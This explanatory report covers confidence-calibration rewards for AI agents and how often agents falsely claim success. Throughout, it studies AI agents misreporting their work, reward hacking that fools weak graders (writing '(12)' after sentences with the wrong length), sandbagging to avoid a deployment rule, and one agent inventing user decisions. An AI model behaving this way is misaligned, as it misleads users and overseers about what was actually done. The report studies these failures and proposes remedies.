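The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so reporting the true probability earns the highest average reward. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70%, 0.45 when it states 90% and 0.40 when it states 100%.

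If a model accurately reports its probability of success, p, its expected reward is p², so being right more often still increases the reward. For example, raising the success rate from 70% to 90% raises the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.81.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this reward and the exam penalties belong to one family. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random for each question, with lower thresholds more likely (in proportion to 1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. Its average score is then exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. A model that overstates its confidence will answer some questions it should have left blank, and one that understates it will leave blank some it should have answered.

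### What the reward achieved on questions

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including ones on mathematics and general knowledge.

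| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on the six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Rewarding only correctness made calibration on the other sets worse than before training.

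The model improved less at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 62.1% for every question would have a Brier score of 0.235, and the trained model scored 0.21. Much of the gain therefore came from learning how often it was right overall. On the six other sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

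The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Telling the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### Extending the reward to agents

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model without tools to versions that could search the web or run code. They measured average confidence on questions that all versions got wrong. On one set of questions, it rose from 86% without tools to 97% after training with search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% after training with code. The researchers suggest that noisy search results can make a wrong answer look well supported, while running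 code gives definite feedback.

They then trained search agents with several calibration rewards and cut calibration error by up to 68%. They also found a possible weakness in Damani and colleagues' reward. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the agent reports zero confidence, so an agent with very low confidence has little incentive to get the answer right. Xuan and colleagues propose a reward that always gives right answers at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0. Under their formula, an agent does best by reporting its true probability of being right only if the confidence terms for right and wrong answers have equal weight.

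These agents still gave one confidence figure for one answer. Hathidara applied the Brier reward to whole tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its attempt would eventually succeed. After the attempt ended, training scored each figure against the outcome. The agent made six attempts at each task, and training favoured those that earned a higher reward than the average of the six.

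Four versions of the reward reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. A control that rewarded the agent only for writing its confidence in the right format left the error at 0.43.

Much of the improvement again came from lowering confidence overall, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts take more steps. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

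Discrimination also improved somewhat. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent had learned which tasks it would probably fail, but it was no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text game, TextWorld, it did improve at this in the first few steps, though the improvement disappeared over the full run.

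A user could therefore rely on such an agent to hand over tasks that are too hard for it, but probably couldn't rely on it to notice when it has made a mistake on a task it can usually do. The evidence comes mainly from one small model, trained once with each version of the reward.

### When the training process cannot check the result

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing Y. The question sets come with reference answers, and a household simulator records whether the mug is in the cupboard. Most delegated work, including the customer merge, has no such record.

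A developer could have a language model grade the merges instead, but the agent would then learn to predict the grader's verdict. Suppose 70% of the agent's merges are right, and the grader approves all of those and 60% of the wrong ones. The agent would earn the most reward by reporting 88% confidence (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6). It would be calibrated to the grader's verdicts but overconfident by 18 points about whether its merges are right. For this reason, Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation of their method.

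A flawed grader also affects how the agent works. The expected reward for an accurate report is now the square of the chance of approval, so the agent can earn more by making a bad merge look good. A proper scoring rule can't correct this, because it only rewards the agent for accurately predicting whatever outcome the developer records.

### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that current agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large tasks that a program can't easily check. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. If graders reward work that looks complete, training will reinforce these behaviours.

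In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

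In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors, but the agent still reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt asked later, the agent could describe the failure. He almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

An agent that admits a failure as soon as someone asks directly already has the information it needs for an honest report, so better knowledge of its own work would not be enough to make its reports honest. Greenblatt also noticed that agents tended to skip the parts of tasks that were difficult and hard to check, as one would expect if training had rewarded them for avoiding visible failures.

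Using another AI model as the grader only partly helps. Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer usually gave a fairly accurate picture, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled it, even when he had told it which kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers' ratings could correlate poorly with real progress because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. If similar reviewers supply the reward in training, they will sometimes reinforce cheating.

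The account has limits, most of which Greenblatt states himself. It rests mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. He often gives agents unusually hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision, and he expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary software work done in close contact with a user. He can't always tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability. He infers the cause from the agents' behaviour, some of which has other possible explanations. For example, Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), perhaps because running over the limit had led to failure in training.

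Greenblatt put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his at about 70%, and the chance that it would be almost entirely gone at about 45%. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the quality of the work, because developers have no reliable grade to train on.

### How often a grader has to catch omissions

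Grading can teach an agent to hide its omissions. Suppose an agent has skipped part of a task. If it admits this, the grader gives it 0.5. If it hides the omission, it scores 1 when the grader misses it and 0 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches hidden omissions with probability d, hiding scores 1 − d on average, so hiding scores higher than admitting unless the grader catches at least half of such cases.

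A developer can lower that requirement in two ways. One is to subtract 1 point when an agent is caught, which makes hiding worth 1 − 2d, so the grader has to catch only a quarter of the cases. The other is to raise the score for an admission to 0.8 instead, so the grader has to catch only a fifth. But the agent then loses just 0.2 by skipping the work and admitting it, which gives it less reason to do the work.

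### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried to avoid this conflict by giving honesty its own reward. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a second message, called a confession, which the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. An agent that hid a skipped part to earn the full 1 point would keep that point, and could also earn the full confession reward by admitting what it did.

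OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to count all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the failure rate among cases where it had something to confess would be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

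The method doesn't require the developer to know whether the main answer was right, so it is a possible response to the missing-label problem. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might still reward honesty more than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. It will get more reward on average by using the trick. If it then lies in its confession, the lie might again fool the grader half the time. But a model that used a trick can show exactly how, and the grader can check one specific admission much more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, the model will get more reward for admitting the trick than for lying about it.

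In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions, on writing tasks where each sentence had to have a set number of words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted almost all of its violations.

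Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it became much more likely to state that it had broken a specific instruction. When it had behaved well, training made little difference, so the model had not simply learned to confess to everything. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which a model might deliberately answer badly to avoid triggering a rule against deploying models that score above 50%. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

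The researchers also tested whether a confession helps an outside monitor detect what influenced a model's answer. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many others a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. Some of these tests measured the influence of a hint, which the model wouldn't be expected to confess as a violation.

The argument that honesty is easier is weaker when a shortcut is very hard to detect. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of honest admissions and rejects the rest because it misunderstands them. Staying silent then earns more if the grader would catch the shortcut less than 5% of the time. A grader will easily verify an admission that the agent never ran the tests, but it may not follow an explanation of a subtle flaw in a research design. Confessions will therefore probably help least with hard-to-check work, which is Greenblatt's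 main worry.

Most of the failures that OpenAI found happened because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake or because the instructions were ambiguous. An agent therefore won't confess to a misreading of "duplicate" that it never noticed.

### Agents that learn to doubt everything

Rewarding honesty alone can make an agent less accurate. If a developer rewards calibration and ignores whether the answers are right, a model can earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Under badly designed rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

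The failure is harder to notice when it affects only difficult questions. Suppose the reward includes correctness but counts the squared error twice. With an accurate report, the expected reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative when p is below a half. A model can then earn more by failing on purpose, with zero confidence, than by making an honest attempt that is 40% likely to succeed. The results for one of the question sets fit this pattern.

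| Difficulty | Accuracy with a reward for right answers only | Accuracy with the squared error counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | 43% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 10% |

The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but had little effect on another. Damani and colleagues count the squared error once, which avoids the incentive to fail. Accuracy under their reward stayed close to that of the model trained only for right answers.

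Developers can also choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit work where errors do a lot of harm. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models generally became less overconfident under such rewards. But even a reward that in theory gives no incentive to fail can be hard for a model to learn from. With one of these rewards, accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set was 33%, compared with 53% under the reward for right answers only.

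A similar problem could arise with confessions. OpenAI's grader rewards a model for covering its uncertainties, and none of the criteria OpenAI describes penalises listing trivial ones. An agent could satisfy such a grader by listing thirty minor doubts about a database merge, and the user might never reach the important one about couples who share an account.

A developer can use the explicit thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose to test whether an agent is too doubtful or too confident. The developer gives the agent the same tasks several times, first with instructions to make its best guess and then with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The agent is too doubtful if, at the 0.5 threshold, it declines tasks that it gets right 80% of the time when it has to guess. It is too confident if it is right on only 60% of the tasks it accepts at the 0.9 threshold. The test requires tasks with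 known answers, so it can't establish how the agent will behave on work that nobody can grade.

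## How often do agents claim success they have not established?

Estimates range from below 2% to above 80%, mainly because researchers count different things and divide by different totals. Suppose an agent merges customer records for 100 companies and gets 20 of the merges wrong. If it reports success on nine of those 20, it has falsely claimed success on 45% of its failures, or 9% of all tasks. If it also claims in 30 of its 100 reports to have run a check that it didn't run, its overclaim rate is 30%, even if most of those merges are correct.

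Researchers have measured false claims on benchmarks and in real use. Smyth and colleagues gave agents files to review and recorded which ones the agents opened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages in customer-service tasks with the state of the database. Transluce, an AI lab, had a language model judge thousands of real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports from real sessions by hand. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers only problems that developers objected to.

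| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that did not disclose a gap in the review | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani | False success | 1,730 failed tasks | 35.6% |
| | The same | All 9,876 tasks | 6.2% |
| Transluce | Overselling of any severity | 4,788 sessions | 34.7% |
| | Severe overselling | The same sessions | 1.8% |
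| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Inaccurate reports by agents on their own work | 16,118 problems that developers objected to | 22.6% |

### File reviews that agents left incomplete

OverclaimBench, a benchmark by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and looking for problems in three code projects. Each set of files fits in every model's context window, so an agent can read all of it. In the prompt, Smyth and colleagues ask the agent to report how it scoped the review, and they don't encourage it to cut corners.

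Twelve models did the reviews inside commercial coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. The researchers counted a file as opened if a single line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results, so a search result could be enough. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of unopened files.

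| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% | 35.9% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| It had not reviewed everything | 152 | 19.6% | 13.3% |

The 80.4% figure combines the first two rows, but only the first counts overclaims. Grok-4.6 left a gap unmentioned in 54 of its 100 runs and made a false claim in eight, while Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but falsely claimed a full review in 36 of 100.

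Each review also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The obvious cause of the extra misses is unread text, not the false claims themselves, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users knew that someone still had to read the rest.

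Getting agents to work more thoroughly didn't make them much more honest about the work they left incomplete. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts to do part of a job. Requiring subagents increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent did not disclose the gap.

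These rates come from long, tedious reviews and are probably higher than they would be for ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence for defects across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against Claude. On the other hand, they could have set a stricter standard for a complete review. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

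### False success in customer service

Advani used runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program checks the final state of the system to decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure.

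| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline tasks, only the agent can access the booking system, so the customer has to take its word that a refund has gone through. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also controls part of the system and can check whether a fix worked. An agent that wrongly announces a repair may therefore learn of its mistake before the conversation ends.

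This explanation is plausible but unproven. Advani treats it as an observation, since the benchmark has only one domain of this kind, with only 15 false successes. The wording of the messages may also matter, because one of the search phrases was about refunds, which come up more naturally in airline and retail tasks. Another 18% of the telecom failures had ambiguous closing messages, but even if all of those were false successes, the telecom share would be 21%, less than half the airline share.

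The customer database is more like the airline case, because neither the user nor the agent will see a billing error until the invoices go out.

Advani found a much higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures (75.8%). Agents can record whether they succeeded when they finish an AppWorld task. The count excludes runs where the agent recorded nothing, and it excludes two of the four agent designs because they recorded success every time they finished. The models were also much older, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

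### Overselling in real coding sessions

Benchmark results don't show how often agents make false claims in everyday work, because the designers choose the tasks. Transluce looked for overselling in real coding sessions from the public dataset *SWE-chat*. Transluce defines overselling as messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports.

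Most of the cases were fairly minor. In one, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link and deployed the code, so the claim was probably true, and the user could easily check it.

Transluce classified overselling as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only blank answers. The agent then made up a list of product decisions, attributed them to the user, and saved the list for other agents to follow. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

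The overall rate of 34.7% is the share of sessions with at least one oversold message, even if the agent later corrected it, so longer sessions have more chances to count. Transluce also found it hard to detect false impressions that an agent creates by omission, so the judge may have missed some.

Transluce's own coding sessions had a much lower rate, with overselling in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions and severe overselling in 0.1%. The difference could come from the tasks, the users, the models or the length of the sessions. Transluce warns against ranking models by their rates in SWE-chat because people used different models for different work. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 17.4% also comes from only 46 sessions.

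Yang and colleagues examined one report from each of 435 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted or did not support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, and more than one in 100 of those. About a fifth of the individual claims that the researchers could settle were unfaithful, judging by the paper's accuracy figures for an automatic detector.

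Their rate of 37.2% is close to Transluce's 34.7%, but the two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both samples came from the same dataset. Their rate is also for single reports, while Transluce's is for sessions. A session usually contains several messages that could oversell the work, so if both studies had applied the same standard, Transluce's rate should have been clearly higher. Transluce probably used a narrower definition or missed some cases.

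A language model judge may be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported each claim in agents' final messages, then compared its verdicts on 99 claims with a person's. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, while the person accepted only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Transluce's judge, Claude Opus 5, is much stronger than the small Claude Haiku model they used, so it may not err by the same amount.

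### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of cases to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the claim was false or corrected it. They sorted 339 claims into eleven subtypes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit more than one group.

| Group | Subtypes (number of claims) | Share of claims |
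|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Required work left undone (110); conditions the work does not handle (71); an intermediate result treated as proof (56) | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | Wrong check result (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong number (11) | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) | 8.3% |

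Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version. A reviewer who saw the test results or the health check might have accepted these reports.

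The percentages may not hold for all false claims, because users can challenge only what they notice. They can easily spot a missing feature but may not notice a wrong explanation for a bug if the fix works.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking, but include finishing work that the agent had wrongly reported as done. Some of that work would have been necessary even after an honest report.

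Users were also unhappier in these sessions. Yang and colleagues labelled 40.3% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The share was still 30.7% after they excluded the message in which the user first challenged the claim. Some of this dissatisfaction may have been about software that still didn't work rather than the false claim.

### What developers object to

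The 22.6% figure in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* is a share of complaints. The researchers looked for points where a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions. About 3,640 involved an inaccurate report. Even if each was in a different session, they would affect only about 18% of sessions. This is roughly half the rate that Transluce found, perhaps because developers don't notice or mention every false claim. The sessions also differ, since most come from another source.

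Developers complained less often over time, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents' coding may have improved faster than their reporting. However, the growth was not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at sessions in code editors and sessions on the command line. Command-line sessions became more common later in the period, which may explain part of the trend, because inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of complaints on the command line and 20.4% in editors.

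### What reports leave out

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final messages refer to about one action in eleven. To test how much of the work a reader could reconstruct, they gave a language model only the final message and had it list the kinds of actions the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

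They also compared the final messages with the plans that agents had stated earlier. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. When it departed from the plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. For example, an agent that planned to back up the customer records, merge them and test the result might skip the backup but still write a report that reads as though it had followed the plan. The measure compares only the order and type of actions, so it doesn't establish that any particular report was false.

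*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests whether omissions matter by comparing the instructions a user would give after reading an agent's report with those the user would give if the report included the missing facts. For example, a user who reads "Duplicates merged" might tell the agent to send tonight's mailing. If the report added that the agent had merged the records of couples who share an e-mail address, the user would probably tell it to undo the merge first.

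### What the developers have measured

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

Claude Fable 5 seems to have improved greatly on one of these tests. Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code work at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Both results can be right, because a model may learn to summarise code work honestly without learning to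 report that it skipped part of a long review.

The same card also draws on 886 real sessions to describe problems in Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5, a more restricted model (summarised in *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, 2026). The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These descriptions of recurring failures don't give a rate to compare with the other studies.

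Newer models have not improved in every respect. Anthropic states in a later card that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The pressure came from system prompts (a company's standing instructions to a model) that asked the model to assert things it knew to be false. Agents overstating their work unprompted is a different problem, though a company could also cause false completion claims through such system prompts.

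Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but Smyth and colleagues quote the card's statement that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports on incomplete reviews among the models they tested, and that rate was still 59%. OverclaimBench did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so its rates may not apply to them.

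### Mistakes, omissions and learned misreporting

An agent might make a false claim because it is mistaken, because it left something out of a short message, or because it learned in training to describe unfinished work as complete. A mistaken agent needs better checks, an agent that omits too much needs clearer instructions about what to report, and a learned habit probably requires changes to training.

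Many of the false claims in real sessions look like mistakes. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only when it reread the routine after the user had seen the same errors again. Until then, the agent could honestly have reported only that the fix was untested. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* offers some support for this explanation with its finding that inaccurate reports and faulty code appear in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would by chance.

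In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This makes mistakes a less convincing explanation for the false claims, because agents that had only lost track of a few files should have made them mostly in reviews that were nearly complete.

The sparseness that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured barely depended on whether the code later needed correction. This suggests ordinary brevity more than an attempt to hide failures. Omission may also explain many of Grok-4.6's misleading reviews, although the prompt asked for the scope. Omission doesn't explain the 409 reviews in which an agent stated that it had covered everything.

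Part of the evidence that models learn to misreport comes from o3, an earlier OpenAI model that made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still failed to disclose that the review was incomplete in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They may have learned to admit when a task was impossible, but not when they had left a possible task unfinished.

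Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce the habit, though they tested neither. One is poor grading, which Greenblatt of Redwood Research also blames. The other is that the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does what it reports. It then never learns the difference between reporting work and doing it, and makes false claims only when it meets longer or more tedious work. If poor grading is the cause, developers should be able to find false claims during training, but if easy tasks are the cause, they would find almost none until they tried harder ones.

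Evidence is mixed on how task difficulty affects false claims of success. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. This is probably because agents often fail easy tasks by overlooking something, whereas hard tasks produce errors that are difficult to miss. If so, many of the false successes on easy tasks are mistakes rather than cheating.

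More reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent false success either. Among Advani's customer-service agents, a Qwen model trained to reason at length before answering had the highest rate, claiming success in 79% of its failures. In the failed runs, it tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. A mistaken agent and an agent trained to look successful could both reason this way.

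The low telecom rate also has more than one possible explanation. A customer's reply could correct a mistaken agent, or it could make a false claim pointless because the customer would notice it was false. Researchers could test these explanations by showing the agent, but not the customer, the true state of the system. If false success became as rare as in telecom, the agents had probably been mistaken. If it stayed common, lack of information would not be the main cause.

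Ordinary session logs often can't settle the question. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, about 48% of the causes assigned to inaccurate reports were "cannot determine". On the evidence so far, mistakes probably account for many of the false claims in everyday coding, while a learned tendency to report completion is a better explanation for the explicit false claims on OverclaimBench. Three further tests would give stronger evidence:

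- **Question a copy of the agent.** Researchers could pause a run just before the final report and ask a copy of the agent which files it had not opened, without letting it use any tools. If the copy answered correctly and the original then claimed a full review, the false claim was probably not a mistake.
- **Count understatements.** Honest mistakes should sometimes make the work sound worse than it is. OverclaimBench did not look for this, because it put every review that opened all the files in one category, whatever the agent had said about it. Yang and colleagues' collection of challenged claims would also contain few understatements, since users have little reason to dispute them.
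- **Change only the grader.** Developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one grader that sees only the final report and another that also sees the log of actions. If the first copy made more false claims on new tasks, this would be direct evidence that training had caused them.

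## How should a completion claim be written and scored?

A completion claim is most useful when the agent tells the user what it confirmed and what it did not. This also makes the claim easier to score, because a grader can check each statement against the agent's log and the resulting state of the system.

### Two reports on the same merge

Suppose the agent has merged every pair of customer records that share an e-mail address. It might write:

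"Done! I removed all the duplicate customers and verified that everything works. Billing is not affected. Let me know if you notice any issues."

A better report on the same work would separate what the agent observed, what it did without checking, what it assumed, and what it could not check.

| Kind of statement | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Done and observed | "I merged 214 pairs of records. A new search finds no two records with the same e-mail address, and the database holds 18,402 orders, as it did before." |
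| Done but not checked | "I saved a copy of the original records, but I have not tried to restore any from it." |
| Assumed | "I treated records with the same e-mail address as duplicates. In 12 of the 214 pairs the names differ, so these may be couples who share an account. I did not look for people who signed up with two addresses." |
| Could not check | "I have no access to the billing system. The first invoices since the merge go out on the 31st." |

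The better report lets the user restore the 12 merged pairs before the invoices go out. It doesn't improve the merge itself, and the agent should have asked about those pairs before merging them. The agent should put the pairs at the top of its message, because the user has to decide what to do about them, and leave the order count until last.

Transluce, the lab that measured overselling in coding sessions, counts a caveat only if it names the specific gap. "Let me know if you notice any issues" fails because it would fit any piece of work. "I have no access to the billing system" passes, but only for billing, so an agent that mentions billing and leaves out the 12 pairs has still oversold the merge. Transluce also checks whether an accurate statement would have been easy to make and whether a reasonable user would be misled. It doesn't penalise enthusiasm, or estimates clearly presented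 as estimates.

### Saying what a check covered

Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim state what item or version it covers, under what conditions it was checked, what record supports it and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have given the 19-millisecond result, mentioned the stand-in, and added that start-up in the real program had not been checked.

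In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which showed that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean". The same line can also appear when the checker has found errors, so it showed only that the check had run. If the agent had quoted the line beside its claim, the user could have seen this.

These details matter because agents often test something close to what the user asked for instead of the thing itself. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* found that in 75.3% of failed runs, agents either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a helper or stand-in instead. For example, an internal merge routine can pass the agent's test while the live service still runs the old code.

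An agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extend software features over several stages. They ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Test coverage made more difference. Stages in which the agent tested every criterion passed 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when it tested only some, though easier tasks may account for part of that gap. "All my tests pass" is therefore of little use to a user unless the agent also states what the tests covered.

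The next reader of a completion claim may be another agent, or the same one in a new conversation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same software and found 1,251 cases in which a change broke a test that protected existing behaviour. In 1,111 of them, the test came from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken something it had built itself. One agent concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, redesigned the code and broke two tests from its own previous request. A saved note of what each change had to preserve might have helped, although the study didn't test this.

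### When should the user check?

Suppose an undetected failure costs the user $100, a check costs $5, and a check always finds a failure in time to avoid the loss. If the work is right with probability p, accepting it unchecked costs $100 × (1 − p) on average. The user should check when that is more than $5, which happens when p is below 95%.

The table shows what happens to a user who believes the agent's figure and follows this rule.

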